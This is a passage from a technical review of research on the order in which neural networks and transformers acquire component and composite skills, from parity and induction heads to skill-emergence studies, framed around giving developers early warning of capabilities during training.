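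Parity also gives an example of parts that are useless until the whole exists. One way to train a deep network is layer by layer, making each layer as useful as possible by itself before adding the next. Barak and colleagues found a deep network for which this method did no better than guessing, because no layer improved the answers without the others. Training all the layers together gave near-perfect accuracy.

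Hidden progress doesn't always lead to success, either. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reviews work on transformers trained with partly wrong labels. Transformers favour simple functions so strongly that researchers can construct partly mislabelled datasets on which the models fail.

### Chains of facts in a transformer

Finding relevant bits is very different from answering a question in steps. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies a task closer to the Dallas question. In the paper's example, the model is told that John is a quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, and is asked which day John plays. The model has to supply the fact that quarterbacks play football.

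Their formal version alternates between facts in the model's memory and facts in the prompt. There are N objects. Each fact table is a permutation, which sends every object to a different one or to itself. The k memory tables π₁, …, πₖ never change, so the model can learn them, but each prompt contains k new tables σ₁, …, σₖ. Given a starting object x, the model has to compute

σₖ(πₖ( … σ₁(π₁(x)) … )).

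Here is an example with three objects and k = 2.

| Table | Found in | 1 goes to | 2 goes to | 3 goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₁ | memory | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| σ₁ | prompt | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| π₂ | memory | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| σ₂ | prompt | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Starting from 1, the chain goes to 2, back to 1, then to 3, and stays at 3. The training examples contain the prompt tables, the starting object and the final answer, but never the memory tables or the objects in between.

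Partial knowledge barely improves accuracy in this task. Suppose there are five objects and a learner has three of the five entries right in every memory table. With one memory table, its accuracy would be 60%, halfway from guessing (20%) to perfect (100%). Because the prompt tables are random, these fractions multiply along the chain. Over 16 memory tables, the learner gets only (1/2)¹⁶, or about one part in 65,000, of the way from guessing to perfect, and it would take billions of examples to detect the improvement. If even one table is no better than a guess, neither is the whole answer, however accurate the other 15 are.

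Wang and colleagues turn this into a general bound using the statistical-query model of learning. In this model, a learner makes queries instead of handling individual examples. Each query returns the average of a chosen function of the input and the label, with an error of up to a tolerance τ. A gradient is an average of this kind, and *n* examples are enough to estimate an average to within about 1/√n. They prove that a learner given only k-fold chains needs at least N^Ω(k) queries or a tolerance of N^−Ω(k) or smaller, where Ω(k) means some constant multiple of k. Either the computing time or the number of examples therefore grows exponentially with the length of the chain, even though about kN log N examples are enough in principle to determine the tables.

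The bound doesn't rule out every learning method. The same kind of bound applies to parities, but ordinary algebra solves a parity quickly when the labels have no errors, because it works with individual examples rather than averages. For gradient descent, the statistical-query model is a useful guide but not an exact description.

### What easier chains change

Learning becomes much easier if the training data also contain shorter chains. Wang and colleagues use chains of 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on. Each step looks up one memory table and then one prompt table. A transformer with log₂k + 1 layers can solve a chain of k steps by doubling. Its first layer computes single steps, its second joins two single steps into a double step, and its third joins two double steps into a chain of four. A chain of 16 steps therefore requires five layers.

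They prove that gradient descent finds this solution from about k⁴N⁶ examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. In one version of the proof, training begins with the shortest chains and moves on to longer ones in stages. In the other, the training data includes chains of every length from the start, and the network still learns the short ones first.

The layers form in this order because each one gets no training signal until the one before it has formed. Before the second layer has learned anything, it attends equally to every position, so its output is the same average everywhere. The third layer has to find the right position by comparing those outputs. Since they are all the same, changing what the third layer attends to doesn't change the answer, and its gradient is zero. In an idealised version of the training, where the averages contain no sampling noise, each gradient step completes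 one more layer.

Early warning requires a learning order that nobody imposed through the data, and this result is about as close as theory comes to showing one. But Wang and colleagues designed the network with the solution in mind. They fixed the matrices that copy information between positions, set all attention weights to zero at the start, and gave the network a separate output for each chain length. An ordinary transformer starts from random weights, so its later layers should receive a weak signal instead of none, and the order could be less strict.

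Their experiments matched the proofs. With five objects and 16-fold chains, a five-layer network trained in stages learned each chain length at the end of its stage, and finally the whole task. With five objects and 8-fold chains, a four-layer network learned the task from mixed data. Its first four training steps changed only the attention layers, and later steps trained the outputs. The loss could not reach zero for any chain length until the outputs had been trained, so the attention layers were trained before the network's answers were reliable.

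They also tested whether a standard transformer, with learned embeddings and the Adam optimiser, could learn 4-fold chains. It learned them from a mixture of 100,000 examples of 1-, 2- and 4-fold chains, but another transformer trained only on 4-fold chains did not. This is better evidence about ordinary models than the results from the specially built networks, though it covers only one chain length and one fairly small amount of training.

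We can't predict when direct learning becomes impossible from the formulas alone, because they leave out constants, and the one in Ω(k) is part of the exponent. With five objects and 16-fold chains, k⁴N⁶ is about 1 billion and N^k is about 150 billion. With 64-fold chains, k⁴N⁶ rises to about 260 billion, while N^k has 45 digits. But if direct learning scaled as N^(k/4), the figure would be only 625 for 16-fold chains and about 150 billion for 64-fold chains, less than k⁴N⁶ in both cases. Learning from the mixture must be more efficient for long enough chains, but the theorems don't establish how long. For 4-fold chains, k⁴N⁶ is larger than N^k whatever the number of objects, so the formulas can't explain why the standard transformer failed.

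Short chains may well be easy to learn directly, since Ye and colleagues' small transformers learned two-fact chains without training on the single facts. But Michaud and colleagues' networks failed to learn a 16-bit parity without training on smaller parities.

### Learning in stages more generally

In both the staircase and the chain tasks, a network learns something, stops improving for a while, and then learns something else. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics. A saddle is a point where the loss is flat to a first approximation but falls as you move away in some direction, like a mountain pass. Gradient descent slows near a saddle because the slope is slight, and speeds up as it leaves.

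*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) explains why these points are so common. A network with two hidden units (neurons or attention heads, for instance) can exactly reproduce the best solution available to a network with one, for example by setting the second unit to zero, and the gradient is zero there too. So the best solutions of small networks reappear in larger ones as points where the gradient is zero, usually saddles. In many of the networks studied, training passes near these points in turn and brings one or a few more units into use each time.

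In some networks, including a simplified form of attention, chance determines the order in which units come into use. Suppose the strength *v* of each unit grows at the rate *v*², and two units start at 0.010 and 0.008. After 99 units of time, the first has reached 1 and the second only 0.038, so a small initial difference has produced two separate stages. In other networks, the stages come from the data, because the network learns strong patterns faster than weak ones.

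The stages can also shrink or vanish. Zhang and colleagues found that larger initial weights shorten the plateaus. In linear networks, making all patterns in the data equally strong removes every plateau but the first, so the network learns the patterns together. In the simplified attention model, adding more heads shortens the plateaus. This would make early warning harder if it also happened in large models, but nobody has shown that it does.

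Their analysis of training covers only two-layer networks, although simulations of deeper ones often show similar stages. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* proves results about how deep networks leave the first saddle. It suggests, but doesn't prove, that later saddles follow.

Even where the stages are clear, they may not correspond to anything a person would call a step. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin et al., 2026) studies tasks in which a network has to combine a sequence of operations, such as turning a clock hand several times by different numbers of hours. A two-layer network that starts from extremely small weights works on all the turns at once and learns the answer as a sum of waves around the clock face, one frequency at a time. A slow wave on its own gives a broad hump around the right hour, and faster waves narrow it. A person would probably add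 the first two turns instead, then the third, and so on.

The order of the frequencies depends on how the input encodes the hours as numbers, so changing the encoding can change the order without changing the task. A test of whether the network can add two turns would miss these stages. Marchetti and colleagues also show that the number of neurons the two-layer solution needs grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. They construct deeper networks that, unlike the two-layer one, compute partial sums by combining neighbouring pairs. A deeper network can therefore use fewer neurons by working in recognisable steps, but a network can manage without those steps if the sequence is short.

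### Parts that grow together

Training on worked solutions also supplies signal for the parts, because every step has its own correct answer. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) applies this to depth-first search, which looks for a path through a network of one-way links by following links to unvisited places and going back a step at each dead end. The paper proves that a two-layer transformer can learn the method from written-out searches, and that it then works on every network of the same size, including ones it has never seen. Ma and Sojoudi checked all their theorems with the proof-checking language Lean.

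The search requires two abilities, moving forward and going back, and each has its own attention head. Both heads grow stronger throughout training, the forward one about twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, so the model goes back only when there is nowhere new to go. Because neither head forms before the other, an alarm tied to one of them would have to depend on its strength.

Having both heads wasn't always enough for the model to search correctly. Ma and Sojoudi tested it on about 64,000 situations from 300 random graphs. It handled most kinds of situation correctly from about time 40 in training. The exceptions were situations where the current place had a link back to the one the search had just come from. In those, both heads raised the score of the previous place, and the model didn't reliably choose the new one until about time 20,000. The model would have passed a test of the two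 abilities in simple situations long before it could search every graph correctly.

The proof covers only the case where the first layer is fixed in advance and the training data consist of one carefully chosen graph with its places relabelled in every possible way.

### When the order can be relied on

For composites of the kinds in these theorems, gradient descent learns the parts first when the data contain a separate training signal for each, because this takes fewer steps than learning the composite directly. Whether direct learning is also practical depends on the training budget. Learning a four-bit parity among 100 bits directly takes about a million steps, which is few by modern standards. Among 10,000 bits, the same formula gives a trillion steps. A developer who knew the leap of a dangerous capability could compare the number of steps needed to learn it directly with the number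 planned for the run, and rule out direct learning if it needed far more.

No one can do this calculation for a real capability yet. The formulas apply to random bits and random tables, where a wrong guess doesn't improve predictions at all. In ordinary text, a half-right idea usually improves some predictions, so direct learning may be much easier than the formulas suggest. Ordinary text also contains easier versions of most difficult tasks, which favours learning the parts first, but a developer can't be sure that it contains the ones an alarm relies on. Even if the developer knew for certain that the network would learn the parts first, they would still have to work out what the parts look like inside it. The parts might be familiar, like a two-step chain, or strange, like a wave around a clock face.

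## Circuits that form in sequence inside transformers

Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, are the best-studied case in which one learned part of a transformer depends on another. Researchers know which earlier head an induction head usually depends on, can measure both, and can alter either one during training to see how the other changes.

### How an induction head works

An attention head computes a key, a query and a value at every position in the text. The value is the information the head can move from that position, the key works like a label on it, and the query works like a search term. The better the query at the current position matches the key at an earlier one, the more of the earlier position's value the head moves to the current position.

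Suppose a model has read the sequence a b c a b and has to predict the next token. If the letters stand for random tokens, nothing in the training data helps, but c is a good guess because it followed b last time. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) describes how two attention heads in different layers produce this guess.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it, and adds the identity of that token to the current position.
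2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the final b with what the previous-token head added at each position.
3. It finds a match at the position of c, attends there, and copies c to the output.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | b | c | a | b |
| Added by the previous-token head | – | a | b | c | a |

The token at position 5 matches the b added at position 3. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that c and the second b share no information at first, which is why the task takes two attention layers.

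To find induction heads, researchers give the model a long string of random tokens twice in a row. For each token in the second copy, they measure how much attention weight a head gives to the token that followed it in the first copy. *What Survives the Reset* classifies a head as an induction head if this weight averages above 0.3, and as a previous-token head if the head gives more than 0.5 to the preceding position.

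### Evidence that one head needs the other

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked induction heads through the training of 34 models. They measured how much lower a model's prediction loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed flat. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models never developed the heads and gained little from the longer context.

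Copying from earlier text should make some predictions better and others worse, and both happened in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. The models became better at completing "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Timing alone couldn't settle the cause. Olsson and colleagues note that the models might have been learning to combine layers in general, which would have made induction heads and many other mechanisms possible at once. So they changed the architecture to mix each position's key with the key before it:

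new keyⱼ = s · keyⱼ + (1 − s) · keyⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own *s*, between 0 and 1. The key at c now contains some information about b, so the model no longer needs a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models developed the ability they otherwise lacked, and deeper models developed it earlier. This experiment is much better evidence of dependence than timing, because it supplies the prerequisite's output and leaves the rest to training.

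The evidence is weaker for larger models. In small models made only of attention layers, switching off the induction heads removed almost all the benefit of a long context. Olsson and colleagues did not run this test on their largest models and had only 15 checkpoints of each.

They also saw signs in GPT-2 of a different route, which doesn't use a previous-token head. An earlier head attends from the final b back to the first b and copies its position, which is 2. The later head then attends one place further on, to position 3.

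Later work narrowed the paper's broader hypothesis that induction heads account for most in-context learning. Şahin and colleagues, whose models learned to answer "Cairo" without the usual surge of induction heads, also recomputed the 50th-versus-500th-token measure using only tokens that copying could not predict. The sudden jump in the ordinary model disappeared, so the original measure had mostly reflected copying.

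### Three parts that grow together

A working induction circuit needs more than a previous-token head. Singh and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of two labelled images followed by one of the images again, with the task of giving its label. They divided the circuit into three parts: recording the previous item, matching it, and copying the answer to the output. They then trained more networks in which some of these parts worked correctly from the start.

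Fixing only where the previous-token head attends still left a plateau and a sudden transition, much as before. Fixing everything the first layer does shortened the transition from about 200,000 training iterations to about 75,000. The loss fell more or less smoothly only when a single part remained to be learned. These results agree with those of Olsson and colleagues, whose altered keys supplied ready-made information about the previous token. A correct attention pattern determines only which token the head attends to, so the network still has to learn to record and use that token's information.

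Singh and colleagues explain the sudden transition with a model in which the output is a product of the parts. In a simplified version, each part has a strength, *u*, *v* or *w*, and the loss is ½(1 − uvw)². Gradient descent then increases *u* at the rate

du/dt = (1 − uvw) · vw.

If *v* and *w* are already 1, *u* rises from 0.1 to 0.9 in 2.2 units of time. If all three start at 0.1, each reaches only 0.2 by time 5, when the product is still 0.008. By time 9.5, each has reached 0.9 and the product is 0.73. The three parts rise together, but measuring any one of them would reveal progress well before measuring the output would.

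More kinds of image in the training data made matching slower to learn, and more labels made copying slower to learn. Knowing that the previous-token head has formed is therefore not enough to predict how long the model will take to learn matching and copying.

In some settings, the previous-token head gives almost no warning that an induction head will form. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) reports on a two-layer transformer learning a simple matching task. Neither kind of head was detectable at step 120, but by step 200 both were clear and the loss had dropped. The previous-token head therefore appeared at most 80 steps before the induction head, and perhaps no earlier at all.

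A previous-token head is useful for more than induction. Many words consist of several tokens, so knowing the previous token helps a model predict ordinary text even before it can copy. This may be why Howe found that the previous-token head forms before induction in three families of public models. But a part that is useful for other purposes can also form in a model that will never learn induction, which makes it a less reliable warning.

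Şahin and colleagues tested how much previous-token heads alone increase induction in later heads. They took the output of a layer containing previous-token heads from step 5,000 of training and inserted it into the same model with its random starting weights. The highest induction score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, well below the 0.3 threshold for an induction head. The heads that responded most were among the model's strongest induction heads at the end of training, so the starting weights had already favoured them slightly.

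### A part that comes first and gets in the way

An ability that reliably forms before another can still delay it. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a model can either memorise an answer or find it in the text. For example, a model might complete "Alan" with "Turing" from memory, or with whatever surname followed "Alan" earlier in the document.

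In their two-layer transformer, memorisation took one change to the weights and induction took three. Memorisation came first. Once it works, the loss on the prompts it can answer is close to zero, so those prompts provide almost no training signal for induction. Musat and colleagues proved that, in a simplified transformer, the signal falls to a fraction

r + (1 − r)q

of its former strength. Here *r* is the share of prompts about tokens too rare to memorise, and *q* is the share of the remaining prompts where the text departs from the usual pairing. If both are 10%, the fraction is 0.19, so induction gets less than a fifth of the signal it would otherwise have had. Anyone who saw memorisation precede induction in run after run might take it for a prerequisite, when it was actually holding induction back.

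Musat and colleagues also trained three-layer transformers with one head per layer, where an induction circuit could use layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. The starting weights determined which circuit formed, but not in a simple way. One circuit needed a large starting weight in a component it did not use, apparently because that component held back a competing circuit. A developer therefore could not have picked the right pair of heads to watch by looking for the largest starting weights.

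### Abilities that arrive at random times

Chance also affects whether and when an ability appears. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size that started from different random weights. For each run, they looked for the first checkpoint at which the model's most likely next token was the right one for a fixed prompt.

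The prompts tested simple abilities, such as finishing a repeated string, continuing a numbered list, and working out that a sentence about Mary and John should end with "Mary". Runs of the same model size learned to finish the string at very different times, and some of the smaller models never did. All twenty runs at the two largest sizes succeeded, and larger models succeeded earlier on average. The probability of the right token, which could have risen gradually, stayed very low and then jumped between consecutive checkpoints, so the abruptness did not come from scoring answers as right or wrong.

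To find out what had changed, they compared the checkpoint just after the jump with the one just before. They used a form of activation patching, running the earlier model on the prompt but making selected heads attend to the same places as in the later model. Everything else came from the earlier model, including the values its heads moved. After testing every head separately, they chose the 16 that most increased the probability of the right token and transplanted their attention patterns together. This recovered most of the improvement.

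The result shows that the earlier model failed mainly because its heads attended to the wrong places. The rest of the network could already use the information once the heads attended to the right ones. The ability appeared when the researchers changed the attention patterns, which is evidence that it depends on them.

This result may overstate how ready the rest of the machinery was, for two reasons. Baherwani and colleagues chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt, which favours a positive result. Also, copying a string is mostly a matter of attending to the right token, and an attention pattern taken from a successful model already points to that token. The rest of the machinery may be little more than the ability to output a token that a head attends to.

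Much of a capability can exist before the model shows any sign of it, which is encouraging for early warning because a developer could in principle measure those parts. But the last missing part appeared in the same checkpoint interval as the ability. Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of its 143,000-step training run, so an alarm tied to that part would have given notice of less than 0.7% of the run. In the string-copying example, a previous-token pattern and a copying pattern both appeared within one such interval.

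An alarm tied to the other parts would go off earlier, but nobody knows how much earlier, because the transplants went back only one checkpoint. It might also go off in the small models that never learned the task. The transplant couldn't serve as a test for a new capability either, since it requires attention patterns from a model that already has that capability.

Even for a single ability, it is somewhat unclear when a model gains it, because the model might learn to finish one string well before another. Baherwani and colleagues compared the 16 most important heads for different strings in seven of the 410-million-parameter runs. The sets overlapped by 23% on average, well above the 5% expected by chance, but in one run the overlap was only 7%.

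### When the order is an accident

Baherwani and colleagues then studied the search for attention patterns in a task with a known solution. The input is 16 random bits, and the output is another 16. Each output bit is the parity of three input bits, which are listed in that output bit's row of a fixed table. To solve the task, a one-layer transformer has to learn where to attend for every row.

The loss fell in sudden drops separated by plateaus, and each drop corresponded to learning one row. In one example, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads changed from spreading their attention almost evenly to attending to the bits listed in a single row. When training started from different random weights, the network learned the rows in a different order and at different times.

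No row depends on another, and all use the same number of bits, so the order in any one run is a matter of chance. Repeating a run with new starting weights is a useful check for this. If the order changes freely, the earlier items can't have been necessary for the later ones.

The researchers added a bias towards the correct positions, which confirmed that finding them was the hard part. With the bias, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once. The bias made an even bigger difference when each output depended on eight of the 16 input bits instead of three, which raises the number of possible combinations from 560 to 12,870. The network made almost no progress on this harder version in 10,000 steps without the bias, but learned it in under 1,000 with it.

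More attention heads also made learning faster, perhaps because each head searches separately. This may partly explain why larger Pythia models acquired their abilities sooner. But the positions in this task are fixed, whereas an induction head has to find a different position in every text. Baherwani and colleagues caution that attention patterns that vary with the text may behave differently.

### Plateaus that can be calculated in advance

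The parity task doesn't determine the order in which circuits form, but a language with nested structure can. In "the keys to the cabinet are rusty", a model that uses only the nearest noun will predict "is". To predict "are", a model has to identify "keys" as the head of the phrase "the keys to the cabinet".

In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) trained transformers on an artificial language in which every sentence grows from a hidden symbol in three rounds. In each round, every symbol turns into two or three others, and the symbols produced in the last round are the tokens. There are eight possible symbols at each level. The model receives all the tokens except the last, which it has to predict. It never receives the hidden symbols or any information about how the tokens group together.

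Parley tested the models on 27-token sentences, in which every symbol had turned into three. Only about one training sentence in 8,000 had this shape. The grammar allows more than 10¹⁶ such sentences, so a model can't succeed by memorising them.

The loss fell in stages, and Parley calculated the height of the plateaus from the grammar. Let *v* be the number of possible tokens, which is 8, and *f* the share of possible groups that the grammar allows, which is ¼. On average, *vf* = 2 of the eight tokens complete a valid group of three at the end of the sentence, and another two complete a valid pair. Some tokens do both. A model that can't tell whether the last group is a pair or a triple should have a loss of about

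ln(vf) + (1 − f) ln 2 = 1.21,

compared with 2.08 for guessing. If it knows that the group is a triple, the second term disappears and the loss is about 0.69. These formulas are approximations that improve with larger vocabularies, but the first plateau matched its predicted value well.

The model can get from the first plateau to the second by using the tokens just before the last group. If those tokens also form a valid triple, the last group is almost certainly a triple too. Each later stage requires a hidden symbol from further back.

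| Stage | What the model can work out | Additional hidden symbol needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | which tokens fit the last few | none |
| 1b | that the last group is a triple | the one that produced tokens 22–24 |
| 2 | what fits the lowest two levels of rules | the one that produced tokens 19–21 |
| 3 | what fits all three levels | the one that produced tokens 1–9 |

For the later stages, Parley computed the best possible predictions for a model that knows only some levels of the rules. No model limited to those levels can do better on average, so the dependence comes from the task. This is close to unavoidability, the strictest sense of a prerequisite. But it applies to the information in the hidden symbols, which a network might hold in many different forms.

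To check whether the networks represented the hidden symbols, Parley trained probes, which are simple readouts of a network's internal activity, on checkpoints from steps 1,024, 16,384, 262,144 and 2,097,152, one from each stage. For each checkpoint and layer, a separate probe learned from 32,768 sentences to identify a hidden symbol from the network's activity at the last token that symbol had produced. On new sentences, the probes could first identify each symbol at the checkpoint from the stage that needed it.

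Being able to read a symbol doesn't show that the network used it, as with the middle entity in Ye and colleagues' models. Parley did not alter the hidden symbols inside the network to see whether its predictions changed, which Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas and California. The case for dependence therefore rests mainly on the calculation. With only one checkpoint per stage, the results also don't show whether a symbol became readable before the loss dropped or at the same time.

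A developer who knew the grammar could use the loss to tell which stage a model had reached and what it had to learn next. But the calculation only gives the loss at each plateau, and Parley leaves open how much data each stage takes. A model might also never reach the last stage. Transformers with three layers never fully reached the final loss, even after about ten million steps, although three layers were enough when every training sentence had the same shape.

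### From small circuits to large models

The best evidence that one part of a model depends on another comes from experiments on small transformers that change one part during training and observe the other. Baherwani and colleagues worked with models trained on real text, which makes their result more relevant to commercial systems, but their largest model had 410 million parameters and the abilities they studied were elementary. Parley's result covers a single artificial grammar and only the last word of each sentence.

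Induction heads form in larger models, but the heads that make up the circuit change during training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models of about a billion parameters each. It found two-thirds of the heads in the final induction circuit within the first 0.3% to 2% of training. Many strong early heads later faded and were replaced by others, so the circuit at formation overlapped the final one by only about a third. A monitor should therefore measure the function across all heads, because one that followed only a few named heads could show the prerequisite disappearing when other heads were performing the same function.

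Connections between parts can also be indirect. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that, at all three model sizes, replacing the output of a network's first block reduced how much a particular later head attended to the second mention of a word. None of the effect passed directly from the block to the head, so it must have gone through components in between, which the experiment did not identify. A search for prerequisites that followed only direct connections would have missed the first block.

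In all these studies, the researchers could describe a correct solution in advance. They knew which earlier token an induction head should attend to, which bits belonged to each row, and which hidden symbol had produced each group of tokens. For most abilities of a large language model, nobody has such a description to check the network against.

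## The order in which language models acquire skills

Researchers can test a model's behaviour without knowing what the correct circuit looks like. They can give the same tests to a series of checkpoints, note when the model passes each one, and compare the order with that of other models. If the order hardly varies, a developer could use the order found in old models to anticipate what a new one will learn next.

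The most direct test of this idea is *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, in which Liu and colleagues propose the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis. It holds that models acquire skills in a stable order, from components to composites, although nobody arranges the training data that way. The hypothesis makes three predictions:

- A task emerges no later than the composites built from it.
- Different models learn the tasks in a similar order.
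- Tasks that look similar in a model's internal activity have similar learning curves.

### The tasks and the models

Liu and colleagues describe 53 simple tasks and 38 composites, all scored by exact match.

| Task | Kind | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | simple | gTpigTHK | gTpigTHK |
| Form the plural | simple | child | children |
| Translate from Spanish | simple | hola | hello |
| Form the plural, then capitalise | composite | child | CHILDREN |
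| Translate from Spanish, then reverse | composite | hola | olleh |
| Put in lower case, then give the first letter | composite | AFGHANISTAN | a |

"Simple" means only that a task isn't a chain of other tasks on the list. One simple task is to calculate how many pounds of zinc are needed to make 45 pounds of brass that is two parts copper to one part zinc.

The models come from four families with public checkpoints: OLMo-2 (1, 7 and 13 billion parameters), OLMo-3 (7 billion), LLM360 (two 7-billion-parameter models, Amber and Crystal) and Pythia (410 million to 12 billion). The researchers tested about 20 checkpoints of each model, all from the first trillion tokens of training. They usually counted a skill as having emerged when the model reached 80% accuracy.

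Some of the tests are short. The basic arithmetic test has ten questions, and a model that can do 70% of such sums would get at least eight right 38% of the time. The recorded emergence times for these tasks therefore depend partly on luck.

### How well the models agree

Every model learned early to copy and to answer simple questions about pronouns. Switching between upper and lower case came next, followed by producing plurals and "-ing" forms, then translation and other tasks that require knowledge. The harder tasks, including many composite ones, came last.

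Liu and colleagues compared each pair of models using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two models acquire skills in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The paper's text lists nine models, but its main comparison includes a tenth, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, for a total of 45 pairs. In the appendix, they repeat the comparison on the 36 pairs of the original nine models, using other definitions of emergence.

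| Emergence means reaching | Pairs | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accuracy | 45 | .81 | .64 | .93 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 36 | .79 | .60 | .96 |
| 50% accuracy | 36 | .86 | .60 | .96 |
| half of the model's own best score | 36 | .53 | .09 | .87 |
| 80% of the model's own best score | 36 | .50 | .08 | .77 |

The agreement holds under the stricter requirement of three checkpoints in a row, so lucky scores can't explain most of it. But if emergence times were roughly bell-shaped, two models with a correlation of .81 would still learn about one pair of tasks in five in opposite orders. These would mostly be tasks that emerge close together. A developer already knows that copying comes before three-step arithmetic, and would learn more from the order of tasks that are closer in difficulty.

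The correlations fall sharply when the threshold depends on each model's own best score. Suppose the threshold is half of that score, and two models' best scores on a translation task are 90% and 10%. The stronger model has to reach 45%, which takes real ability, but the weaker one only has to reach 5%, which it might do early with a few lucky answers. Liu and colleagues conclude that models share the order in which they become able to do tasks at all, and that only a fixed threshold measures this.

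Their treatment of failures may also have raised the correlations for fixed thresholds. They gave all the tasks that a model never learned the same emergence time, after the end of training, so two models that fail at the same tasks have the same tasks tied for last. If two models learn the same five tasks out of ten in unrelated orders, and never learn the other five, their expected rank correlation is .86. A relative threshold removes most of these ties, because a model reaches half of its own best score on almost every task. Some of the agreement under fixed thresholds may therefore reflect which tasks are too hard for models of this size, which wouldn't help anyone predict what models learn next.

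### Composites that emerge before their parts

Liu and colleagues report that 54 of 76 composites (71%) emerged no earlier than either of their parts, 19 (25%) emerged before one part but not the other, and 3 (4%) emerged before both. Composites therefore tend to emerge after their parts, since each of these outcomes would have a probability of one third if a composite and its two parts emerged in random order.

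The paper doesn't explain why there are 76 composites here when it lists only 38, or specify whether the count comes from one model or an average over several. The 76 probably refers to a larger collection of tasks. *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) used the same collection and put its size at 130 tasks. Subtracting the 53 simple ones leaves 77. The 76 can't refer to pairs of a composite and one part, since a composite couldn't then come before "both".

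Some of the 54 are weak evidence, because a composite counts as in order even if it emerges at the same checkpoint as its parts or never emerges. Twelve of the 38 listed composites end with reversing a word, and accuracy on composites with reversal usually stayed at zero throughout training, which satisfies the hypothesis automatically.

All three composites that emerged before both of their parts involve finding a first letter. The paper's examples suggest that this happened because the simple task and the composites use different inputs. In the simple task, the model has to give the first letter of a phrase such as "the cat went up the tree", whereas in the composites it gets a single word. A model could easily learn to handle the single word first, and testing it on the simple task would then give no warning of the composite.

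Some composites also have shortcuts. One task is to reverse "Afghanistan" and give the last letter of the result. The answer is "A", the first letter of the original word, so the model doesn't have to reverse anything. Cheng and colleagues limited their main analysis to tasks on which at least one of their models reached 80%. This composite qualified, as did three composites whose last step is to give a first letter. The simple tasks of reversing a word and giving its first letter did not qualify, so an alarm tied to either one would have missed all four composites.

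Even when a composite skill has no shortcut, the fact that a model learns the simple skills first doesn't show that the composite depends on them. Liu and colleagues didn't remove a simple skill from training or change one inside a model, so their results are evidence for the second of the five premises, order, but not for the first, decomposition.

### Predicting a learning curve from similar tasks

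To test the prediction about internal activity, Liu and colleagues summarised each task as a function vector, a list of numbers that represents what the model does during the task. They gave the model prompts with several examples of the task and a new item to complete. They recorded its internal activity at the last token, just before it answered, and averaged this over the prompts it answered correctly. For eight of the nine models they used all the activity after one layer, and for the largest they used the output of a few attention heads that strongly affected its answers.

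They then held out one composite at a time and predicted its learning curve with kernel ridge regression, a method that gives more weight to similar tasks. The similarity of two tasks with vectors *v* and *w* is

K(v, w) = exp(−‖v − w‖² / 2s²),

which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they get further apart. The constant *s* determines how quickly it falls. The predicted accuracy on the held-out task *c* at step *t* is a weighted sum of the accuracies on the other tasks at the same step:

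â_c(t) = w₁a₁(t) + w₂a₂(t) + …

The weights are k(K + λI)⁻¹, where k lists the held-out task's similarity to each of the other tasks, K is the matrix of similarities among those other tasks, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps the weights from becoming extreme. Multiplying by the inverse reduces the weight of tasks that resemble each other, so several near-copies don't dominate the prediction.

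For example, suppose the held-out task has a similarity of 0.8 to one task and 0.1 to another, and these two tasks have a similarity of 0 to each other. If λ is negligible, the weights are also 0.8 and 0.1. At a step where the model scores 90% on the first task and 20% on the second, the predicted score is 0.8 × 90% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%.

The average R² over 26 held-out composites ranged from .68 to .84 depending on the model. One of the best predictions was for translating from French and capitalising the result, where the predicted accuracy of OLMo-2 7B was off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, with an R² of .99. For translating into French and capitalising, R² was only .51.

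R² here is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves after smoothing, so a prediction with the right shape can score well even if its level is wrong. Because most learning curves rise, even a crude guess can have a high R². For example, if a task's accuracy jumps from 0 to 100% halfway through training, a straight line from 0 to 100% has an R² of .75. Liu and colleagues don't compare their method with a simple alternative, such as the average curve of all tasks, so it is hard to judge how much the vectors contribute.

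The average error in accuracy ranged from 7 to 20 percentage points across the models, with a mean of about 10. When Liu and colleagues predicted composites from simple tasks alone, the mean error rose to 24 points. R² usually fell too, but it rose slightly for two models, so predictions from simple tasks can match the shape of a composite's curve but miss its level. They attribute the larger errors to the separate difficulty of combining skills.

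### Why this is not yet a forecast

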